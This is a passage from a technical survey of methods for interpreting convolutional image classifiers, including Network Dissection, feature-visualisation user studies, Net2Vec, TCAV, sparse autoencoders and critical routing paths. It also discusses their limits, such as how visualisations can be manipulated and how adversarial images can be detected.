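The simplest alternative to synthesis is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at those that activate the filter most. This needs no gradient or regulariser. The photographs are naturally varied, and a researcher can also look at those that activate the filter only moderately.

The photographs that activate a filter most strongly may not show which of several correlated features it responds to. For example, dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so the filter could be responding to either. *Feature Visualization* recommends synthesizing images instead, on the grounds that this separates the cause of a response from features that only occur alongside it.

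Both approaches describe the filter's behaviour in general rather than for one prediction, and both can find detectors that nobody thought to look for. For example, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained to classify places.

### Scoring a filter against labelled regions

Describing thousands of filters by eye is slow and subjective. Network Dissection replaces the viewer with a collection of images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts, down to the pixel for most of them. For each filter, the procedure is:

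1. Record the filter's feature map on every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of all its activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the places where it exceeds the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked places and the concept share by the area that either of them covers, with both areas summed over the images.

Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if this ratio, known as intersection over union, is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the filter with the highest-scoring one.

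Suppose a filter is active on 40 cells, a concept such as "wheel" covers 50, and they share 10. Together they cover 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 cells, so the score is 10/80 = 0.125, about three times the threshold, even though three-quarters of the filter's active cells are not on wheels. If they shared only 4 cells, the score would be 4/86, or about 0.047, and the filter would still count as a wheel detector even though 36 of its 40 active cells were not on wheels.

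The threshold is less arbitrary than it looks, because the overlap in this example is far above chance. If 40 active cells are 0.5% of the total, there are 8,000 cells, and a filter that fired at random would share only a quarter of a cell with the wheels on average. The four shared cells are sixteen times that. The 0.5% rule also limits scores, so a concept that fills more than an eighth of the image area can't reach 0.04 even if every active cell lies on it. The label "wheel detector" is best read as "responds to wheels far more often than chance" rather than "responds only to wheels".

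Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels with human raters, using a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes. They kept only the units for which raters accepted an existing human description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units, while a second group accepted the human description for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the collection had too few colour and texture labels. A filter that detects something outside the collection gets a poor score, however consistently it does so.

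Network Dissection also tested whether single filters are worth studying by replacing the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts that people can name therefore correspond to individual filters much more often than to arbitrary mixtures, although some concepts may need a particular combination of filters.

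Because nobody has to look at images to do the scoring, it can be used to compare whole networks. Of the architectures that Bau and colleagues tested, ResNet had the most distinct detectors and AlexNet the fewest. As one would expect, a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

### How many filters match something people can name?

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) asked how many filters match object parts such as wheels and legs. They studied the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to detect objects. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, an expert annotator looked at the ten objects of that class that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted. A filter counted as matching a concept if the highlighted regions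 covered that concept in at least seven of the ten objects.

On average, 7% of the filters matched a part of the given class, 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, mostly colours, textures, and pieces or groups of parts. About 78% matched nothing that the annotators could identify. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

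The 7% is an average per class, not the share of filters that detect some part of some object. For example, a wheel filter counts for cars but not for cats. This may partly explain the gap with *Network Dissection*, where raters accepted a human description for 194 of 256 units at the same depth. The networks also had different tasks, and the raters in *Network Dissection* could accept any kind of concept.

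A second test by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used outlines of 105 parts and counted false alarms across the whole image collection. They improved the filters' results by adjusting the size and position of each detection and choosing the best combination of filters for each part. Even so, only 34 parts had a reasonably reliable detector, compared with 59 when annotators judged the top ten images. A filter's strongest responses can therefore make it look more specific than it is, which is a problem for every method that relies on top-activating images.

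### Describing filters automatically

In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, Nguyen, Weller and colleagues (2021) tag each filter with the classes that activate it most on average, which removes the need for outlines. One filter in VGG-16 got the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander". Readers have to infer what these animals share, probably a black and yellow pattern, because the tags don't name it.

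*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys more flexible methods. One extends Network Dissection to logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water or river) and not blue", which overlap better with a filter's active regions. Because the search also includes the single concepts, its best score can't be lower than theirs, so a higher score is weak evidence that the longer description is right.

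Two other methods use models that connect images with language. MILAN takes the image regions E that activate a filter most and looks for the description d that maximises

log P(d | E) − log P(d)

An image-captioning model estimates the first term, and a language model estimates the second. Subtracting the second penalises descriptions that would be likely for any image. CLIP-Dissect uses a model that places images and text in the same space to compare a filter's top images with 20,000 common English words, and picks the closest word. This removes the need for outlined concepts, but both methods start from the strongest responses, so they have the same problem that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found. A fluent sentence may also make a filter look more specific than a list of tags would.

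### Do the pictures help people predict a filter?

If a picture shows what a filter responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the filter's behaviour on new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception-V1, the network used in *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated a filter strongly and images that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more.

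With synthetic images, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than other people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as is common in publications, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

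Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain behaviour on natural images. That seems to me to justify the test, but it doesn't address the argument for synthetic images, which is about what causes a filter to respond.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the argument about causes in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a filter and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part of the image. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the filter more. Anyone who knew which feature caused the response should have been able to choose correctly.

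People who saw synthetic images answered correctly about 67% of the time, and people who saw photographs did about as well. People who saw no reference images were correct 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored 63%. The squares were all the same size and may not have isolated the relevant feature, but the result does not support the claim that synthetic images are better at revealing causes.

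Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with photographs, and less accurate with synthetic images in every network where the study compared the two. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on the one from Borowski's experiment.

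In a slightly harder version of the task, run on two networks, participants had to compare photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations with correspondingly less extreme ones at the other end, rather than the most extreme photographs. Accuracy with synthetic images fell nearly to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People seem to learn what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about its other responses.

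Görgün and colleagues try to improve the pictures, noting that the usual methods produce repetitive patterns on modern networks. They search for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those from real photographs that excite the unit, rather than one that maximizes the unit's activation. They also give more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so that grass doesn't appear in the picture of a beak detector merely because birds often stand on grass. In their tests, which included a user study, the results were easier to understand than those of earlier synthesis methods. But part of the realism comes from the reference photographs, so looking natural is not evidence that a picture is faithful.

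### Pictures that don't match the filter's behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because synthesis starts from noise. If one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts, the classifier's output blocks the doughnut signal on photographs and the feather signal on synthetic images by holding units at zero, as a1 does in the cat scorer. A final unit adds whatever gets through, so it responds to feathers in photographs but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

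This circuit scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception-V1, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. It adds a term to each unit that is zero for any activation that photographs produce and dominates at higher activations. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the pictures of all 512 units nearly identical without changing accuracy. The method works because synthetic images push units far beyond the range that photographs reach.

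Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few networks will contain such a trick, but it matters for an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. They also looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary Inception-V1. In every layer, they compared the activations caused by each class's synthetic picture with those caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

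Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic picture needn't have natural colours or textures. Differences in the middle layers are more worrying, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. If a synthetic picture of "cat" gets a high cat score through a different path in the network than photos of real cats do, it is a poor guide to how the network recognises cats. The test covered one network, one synthesis method and only pictures of output classes, so it doesn't show how far the problem extends to pictures of filters in the middle of a network.

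Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. For example, one unit might output x3 and another max(0, 10·x3 − 9). Both reach their maximum of 1 at x3 = 1 and their minimum of 0 at x3 = 0, so they can have the same pictures. Yet at x3 = 0.9, the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.

The theorem generalises this. Someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, can guess the midpoint for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting those images guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

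This is a worst-case result, and the 82% accuracy in Borowski's experiment shows that pictures do carry information about trained networks. But accuracy dropped sharply on less extreme photographs, as one would expect if knowing a maximum is little help in predicting the values below it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs too. They add that others have found ways to manipulate top-activating photographs as well.

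### What happens when one filter is removed?

A filter can have a clear description and still make no difference to the output. To test for this, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ablated the 256 filters their annotators had described. They set one filter's feature map to zero at a time and measured the average fall in each object class's score.

On average, nine filters stood out as important for a given class. Removing these nine lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. About 40% of the important filters matched a part of the object, compared with 7% of all filters, and 18% matched nothing recognisable, compared with 78% of all filters. In this network, the filters that people could describe were much more likely to be important.

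However, Morcos and colleagues suggested in 2018, as Borowski and colleagues report, that units with easily understandable features play a less important role in a network. The two findings may be compatible, because importance depends on what is measured. If removing a filter ruined one class out of 1,000 equally common ones, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the filter would look unimportant by that measure. Similarly, setting the cat scorer's unit b2 to zero changes nothing for the complete face but lowers the score for whiskers alone from 1 to 0.

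Both kinds of result also depend on the replacement value. Spoofing probably causes some of the damage from zeroing 247 filters at once, which would make the nine important filters look less dominant than they are. Removing filters one at a time can also miss filters that compensate for each other, as occlusion did with the ears and the whiskers.

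## Is a concept held by one filter or by a combination of filters?

The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, while the image collection behind Network Dissection has labels for 1,197 concepts. If each filter represented exactly one concept, most of these concepts would have no filter. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) begins by arguing that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need for a complex scene, so the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of filters. These counts don't show which concepts need combinations or how many filters each one takes, and a network may not represent some of the 1,197 at all.

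### Three concepts in two filters

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues described a filter that responded to wheels on cars and legs on cows. Suppose a network has such a filter, f1, and another, f2, that responds to wheels and windows.

| Object at this position | f1 | f2 | f1 + f2 | f1 − f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Leg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

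Neither filter isolates wheels, because f1 also responds to legs and f2 also responds to windows. If wheels and legs cover equal areas, f1 has an intersection over union of 0.5 with each of "wheel" and "leg". Network Dissection would label f1 a detector for one or the other, and either label would describe only half of the area where f1 is active. Combining the filters separates all three concepts. The sum f1 + f2 exceeds 1.5 only for wheels, while the difference f1 − f2 exceeds 0.5 only for legs and falls below −0.5 only for windows. However, a leg in front of a window would also produce (1, 1) and be mistaken for a wheel.

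### How much a combination gains

Net2Vec learns such weights from labelled images while leaving the network unchanged. To outline a concept, it computes this value at every position:

σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

Aₖ is the activation of filter k, Tₖ is the filter's threshold from Network Dissection, and the bracket is 1 where Aₖ exceeds Tₖ and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and positions where this value is above 1/2 count as part of the concept. The formula has no constant term, so in the example above a third filter that responds to all three objects would have to supply the −1.5.

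A second version predicts only whether the concept is somewhere in the image. It averages each channel over all positions, then learns a weighted sum plus a constant. This version is more prone to error because a picture with a leg in one corner and a window in another has the same averages for f1 and f2 as a picture with one wheel.

Fong and Vedaldi compared these combinations with the best single filter for each concept on images held out from training. In the last layer of AlexNet, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts when outlining and 88.1% when classifying. In the first layer, the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%. Combinations typically raised outlining scores to two to four times those of single filters in networks trained on labelled photographs, and to five to six times in networks trained without labels. When combinations did worse, the concept usually had few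 training examples or covered less than 1% of the image, so the difficulty of learning the weights explains these failures better than the filters do.

A typical concept needs several filters, but far fewer than the whole layer contains, and the number depends on the concept and the task. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classifying, scenes needed about 15 filters, and performance on most other categories stopped improving by 50.

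A single filter can also serve several concepts. One filter in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, and was useful for all three animals. Even the best single filter for "dog" missed many dogs completely, because its activation never crossed the threshold in those images.

These combinations are learned, so this result is consistent with the finding of Bau and colleagues that random mixtures of filters match far fewer concepts than the filters themselves. For about 82% of the concepts in the last layer, a filter's weight in the combination correlated with how well that filter did alone. Single filters look like partial detectors that a good combination adds together, whereas a random one mixes them regardless of what they detect.

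### Testing whether a class depends on a concept

A set of weights that finds stripes in a layer does not show that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* addresses this with a method called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors:

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photographs. Thirty of each concept were enough in one of the paper's tests.
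2. Record the activations of one layer on both sets, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
3. Take the vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. This is the concept vector.
4. For each photograph of the class, compute S = ∇h · v, where h is the class score as a function of the layer's activations. S is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move slightly towards the concept.
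5. Report the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive.

The last number ignores the size of S, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount gets a 1. The method also produces a vector for any set of images, even a meaningless one. It therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and drops a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

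The same paper tested TCAV on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture, which gave a known answer to compare with TCAV. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions got worse, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. People who judged these networks from saliency maps did little better than chance.

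In the two-filter example, the result depends on the choice of comparison photographs. Suppose the "car" score is ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1.5), so legs alone cannot raise it. On a picture of a wheel, the score's gradient is (1, 1). If the comparison photographs contain only background, the concept vector for legs is (1, 0), S is 1, and legs appear to count towards "car". If they also include wheels and windows, the classifier with the widest margin gives a vector in the direction (1, −1), and S is 0. Repeating the first test with more pictures of background would not reveal the mistake. The paper's remedy for related concepts is to train the classifier on one against the other, for example striped against dotted textures.

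### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec and TCAV only find concepts that someone thought to collect pictures of. Finding combinations without such a list requires some assumption about how networks arrange concepts, and the usual one is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

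x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

where x is the list of activations in a layer, the fⱼ are the feature directions, and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero for any one input. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles, so the others must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. It would also explain mixed units, since a unit responds to every feature whose direction has a positive component along it.

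A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that searches for these directions. It rewrites the activations as a longer list z, then tries to rebuild the original from it:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = Dz + d

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. Newer versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many features may be active. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually with length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the zⱼ, without changing x̂.

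For the two filters, an autoencoder with three features can do this exactly:

| Feature | Formula | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | √2 · ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| Leg | ReLU(f1 − f2) | (1, 0) |
| Window | ReLU(f2 − f1) | (0, 1) |

A wheel activates only the first feature, with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Without that feature, the autoencoder would have to describe a wheel as a leg plus a window, with a penalty of 2. The pressure to use few features therefore separates wheels from the other objects without any labels. It also makes the autoencoder describe a real leg in front of a window as a wheel.

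In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out that older techniques such as k-means clustering and principal component analysis also rebuild activations, but under different constraints from sparse autoencoders. They found that sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately for a given number of active features and are easier to train on large datasets.

### Are the learned features concepts?

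*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. They trained autoencoders on CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match photographs with captions. They scored each unit by the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly the images activate it, so a unit that responds only to koalas scores high. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units. When 71 people compared the images that most strongly activated two units, their judgments matched the score 79% of the time.

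They also showed that the features affect what a model does. LLaVA, a language model that takes images through CLIP, wrote a love poem about a blank white picture. As they raised the "pencil" feature, the poem turned into one about pencils. However, the autoencoder accounted for only 66.8% of the variation in the activations with 20 active features, and 31.3% with one, so the explanation leaves out whatever the network does with the rest.

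Most of these results come from transformers. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and measured how often a feature's top images belonged to a single class. Giving more weight to activations that already stood for one concept made this more common. The ResNet had been trained in a way that encourages such activations, so an ordinary one might benefit less.

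In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) later averaged Pach's similarity score over all features and found that it barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, or even from random activations. A good average is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything. The score was designed for single features, though, so the finding doesn't invalidate the comparison between the best features.

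Klotz and colleagues instead compared features with human labels, such as the colour and pattern of each part of a bird. In every type of autoencoder they tried, groups of up to three features matched a label better than the best single feature did. So the question of whether a concept is held by one unit or a combination also applies to autoencoder features, which were supposed to settle it. All the groups did much worse than a linear classifier trained directly on the activations with the labels. Part of this gap may arise because a group counts as active when any of its features is. This rule suits a concept whose variants are divided among features, but "striped belly" needs stripes and a belly together, just as "wheel" needs both f1 and f2.

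They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off with that attribute. This test clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders of one common type matched the bird labels better, up to 2,048 features, but responded much worse to the edits. A larger set of features is more likely to include one that merely occurs alongside the attribute, so I would trust the edits more than the matching.

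*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. A language model read captions of image patches that activated a feature, described what they had in common, and used the description to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder rebuilt at least 89% of the variation. This correlation was also unrelated to Pach's similarity score. The captions lose visual detail, which may partly explain these results, and the check against human judgement covered only two features. Even so, the correlation and Pach's score should agree more closely, since both measure the same property.

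Artificial data allow a stricter test because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. On language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. Partly frozen autoencoders are a harder comparison than untrained ones because their remaining parts can still learn.

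The features also change from one training run to the next. Fel and colleagues retrained autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, changing only the random seed. When they paired the most similar directions from two runs, the pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recurred and half were new. The average would be the same if every direction had turned by 60 degrees, but either way the list of concepts depends partly on chance.

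To reduce this instability, Fel and colleagues restricted each direction to a weighted average of real data points, and agreement between runs rose sharply. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, reply that the restricted autoencoders all started from the same directions, so they agreed perfectly before training began. With random starting points on a small language model, the average distance between runs after training was about 0.35 for the restricted version and 0.17 for the ordinary one. The instability is real, but Fel and colleagues' evidence that the restriction reduces it is weak.

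### Filters trained to stand for parts

One can train a network to have fewer mixed filters instead of untangling them afterwards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) do this in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* to give explanations such as "the head filter contributed 2.32% of the score". They argue that pixel-level analysis doesn't name the parts that activated the filters or show how much each part added. They say that someone who receives a computer's plan for an operation will usually want a quantitative explanation too.

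Their method adds a convolutional layer and a training penalty that pushes each of its filters to have a single peak of activation, on the same part of the object in every picture, or none if the part is absent. Nobody labels parts during training. People name the filters afterwards. For one photograph, the contribution of filter d is

gᵈ · xᵈ

where xᵈ is the strength of the filter's activation and gᵈ the gradient of the class score with respect to it. Adding up the filters for the same part gives the part's contribution.

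The decision tree summarises these explanations over a whole class. It starts with one leaf per photograph, holding that photograph's gradients, and repeatedly merges groups, choosing the merger that best keeps the class recognisable with few groups. Each merged node keeps a shared set of gradients and drops filters that matter little. A node near the top might cover standing birds of many species, and one further down might cover a single species in a certain pose. To explain a new photograph, the program follows the branches whose gradients are most similar to the photograph's.

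On a bird classifier based on VGG-16, the top level of the tree had about five groups and was 91.5% accurate, compared with 96.5% for the network. The estimated contributions of parts were off by an average of 1.3% of the score. The estimates for individual filters were less accurate. Their overlap with the photograph's own contributions was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect, and rose only to 0.37 with 430 groups. Errors in single filters can cancel when the filters for one part are added together, so the tree estimates the contributions of parts better than those of individual filters.

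Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is an approximation and that their filters sometimes respond to unrelated things. Their penalty also doesn't work with networks that have skip connections, such as ResNets. A more basic weakness is that the contribution formula is input times gradient, applied to filters instead of pixels, so it keeps the ambiguity of saliency maps even though naming the parts makes the explanation easier to read. For the complete face in the cat scorer, the formula assigns the whole score to the ear unit a1 and nothing to the whisker unit a2, yet removing a1 leaves the score unchanged.

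### What a single layer leaves out

A concept can also be perfectly readable from a combination of filters and have no effect on the output. Suppose the only later unit that receives f1 and f2 computes ReLU(f1 − f2). A wheel then gives zero, as the background does, so both have the same effect on the rest of the network. Net2Vec could still find wheels in the layer containing f1 and f2, and a sparse autoencoder could learn a wheel feature there. But TCAV would report no sensitivity to wheels, and raising the wheel feature would not change the output.

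Even when such a test finds an effect, it doesn't identify the later units that carried it. These methods also don't explain why f1 responds to both wheels and legs. Earlier filters might detect a round rim and a vertical edge separately, or a single pattern that both objects share, such as a dark shape touching the ground. The activations of f1 and f2 would be the same in both cases, and only the connections from earlier layers would differ.

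## How is the pathway behind one prediction found?

Tracing a single prediction through all the layers of VGG-16 requires choosing among its 4,224 channels. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) proposed learning this choice separately for each photograph.

### A gate on every channel

Their method, distillation guided routing, multiplies each channel k by a number λₖ, called a control gate. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a gate above 1 amplifies it. The network's own weights stay fixed. For one photograph, the program looks for the gates that minimise

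−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σₖ λₖ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the full network gives to class i, and qᵢ is the probability that the gated network gives to it. The first term is smallest when the two networks agree. The second is a penalty that pushes every gate towards zero, with γ set to 0.05. The true label does not appear in the formula, so the gates describe how the network reached its answer even when the answer is wrong. The search has three steps:

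1. Set every gate to 1, which gives the full network.
2. Take 30 steps of gradient descent on the gates, keeping each gate between 0 and 10.
3. Among the steps at which the gated network still predicts the original class, choose the gates with the lowest loss. If there are none, reset every gate to 1.

The channels whose gates stay above zero form the pathway. Wang and colleagues call these channels and their connections the critical data routing paths. Their method allows gates above 1 so that the remaining channels can make up for the removed ones. A pathway may therefore contain activations larger than any the full network produced for that photograph.

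They ran the search on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. The table includes two more networks from Wang and colleagues' supplementary material. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of photographs whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Share kept | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 78.65% | 77.21% |
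| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 89.99% | 88.54% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 92.58% | 89.14% |

An average pathway in VGG-16 therefore has about 570 channels. The network's top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, is 70.79% with or without the gates, because step 3 accepts only gates that leave the predicted class unchanged. The small loss in top-5 accuracy is more informative, since step 3 does not require the other four classes to stay the same.

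Two simpler rules removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations, 2% at a time, until the prediction changed. They still kept about 89% of the channels in VGG-16. However, the 13.5% figure also depends on the search settings. At the learning rate and momentum that Wang and colleagues used, the penalty alone takes 29 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0. Their search ran for 30 steps, which is only just enough to switch off a channel that has no effect on the output, so a slightly shorter search would have kept many more channels.

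To test whether the chosen channels matter, Wang and colleagues ablated them in the full network. Setting the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates to zero lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92. That is about six channels per photograph, or 0.13% of the total. Removing the whole pathway brought accuracy close to zero. The large gates mark channels that the network needs, though spoofing may cause some of the damage, and Wang and colleagues did not remove six random channels for comparison.

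### Grouping photographs by their gates

The gates for one photograph form a list of 4,224 numbers, which Wang and colleagues used to compare photographs. When they compared the gates one layer at a time, photographs of the same class formed clearer groups in deeper layers, which is expected if deeper channels are more specific to particular classes.

Within a class, the full lists grouped photographs by composition. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers crouching with their catch. A third group contained photographs that were hard to classify, including a rotated one. Such grouping could help people find unusual images in a dataset.

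Wang and colleagues also asked 400 online workers which of two ways of grouping the photographs of a class looked more consistent. The workers favoured the groups based on gates in 52% of answers and the groups based on the activations of the last pooling layer in 22%, and they saw no difference in the other 26%. The gates came from 13 layers and the activations from one, so the extra layers may explain this clear preference.

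The other comparison was with an earlier method, the feedback network, which learns a gate for every position in every channel, about 13 million in VGG-16. The result was 38% to 35%, with four workers judging each of 100 classes. A gap that small could easily be chance, although Wang's method uses a far shorter list of gates. The workers judged whether the photographs looked alike, which is weak evidence of whether the selected channels produced the predictions.

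### Detecting images made to mislead a network

An algorithm can alter a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that a network labels it "car wheel". Wang and colleagues compared the gates for such adversarial images with those for ordinary photographs. In early layers, the gates for the altered cat resembled those for the original. In later layers, they became less like those for the original and more like those for real car wheels. When the false label was "tiger cat", no clear difference appeared, because the pathways for the two kinds of cat overlap.

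Wang and colleagues then trained standard classifiers to recognise adversarial images from the gates alone, using one to ten photographs per class. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For VGG-16 the AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.919, compared with 0.847 for an earlier method. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-50, at up to 0.93, and much worse on AlexNet, at 0.72 to 0.78. All these tests used one type of attack, aimed at a randomly chosen class. They left out untargeted attacks because these usually change the prediction to a class similar to the original, which their method handles poorly.

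In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) report that detectors based on these gates do not generalise well to attack types missing from their training data. They also criticise the amount of computation needed to run a separate search for every image, and offer an alternative that needs up to 500 times less.

A pathway that helps detect abnormal images does not necessarily explain the network's prediction. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses paths that contain one unit per layer. The program starts with random units, replaces one at a time, and keeps the replacement if a detector that uses the path's activations catches more abnormal images. It does not check whether a unit contributed to the network's prediction. The paper reports that combining several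 such paths detects adversarial images, unfamiliar kinds of image and random noise better than earlier methods.

### Preserving the output does not identify its cause

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, object to searching for a small sub-network that gives the same output as the full network. Such a sub-network can leave out the units that produced the output in the full network.

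The cat scorer has this problem. Suppose we want to explain the complete face, (1, 1, 1), by keeping two of the four internal units and setting the others to zero.

| Units kept | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a1 and b1 | 1 | removed | 1 | removed | 1 |
| a2 and b2 | removed | 1 | removed | 1 | 1 |
| Any other pair | | | | | 0 |

Two pairs preserve the output perfectly. The first is the route through which the ears contributed to the score in the full network. The second works only because removing a1 activates b2, so the score now comes from the whiskers, through a route that contributed nothing in the full network. A search that only compares outputs and counts units would rank the two pairs equally.

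Khakzar and colleagues call a unit dead if its activation is zero for the given image, as b2 is here. To show how badly the search can go wrong, they designed a pruning rule to find irrelevant pathways. At each step, the rule estimates every unit's importance and removes the unit with the lowest nonzero importance. Dead units have zero importance, so they stay, and some become active as other units are removed. They applied this rule to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When 10% of the units were kept, about 69% of the units in the pathway had been dead in the full network.

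Nobody would use such a rule to explain a network, so the 69% shows what the objective permits rather than what usually happens. For Wang's method, the figure was about 8%. Khakzar and colleagues found that this relatively good result depends on starting every gate at 1, which Wang and colleagues had done without discussing its role. With random starting values between 0 and 1, the pathways matched the originally active units much less closely.

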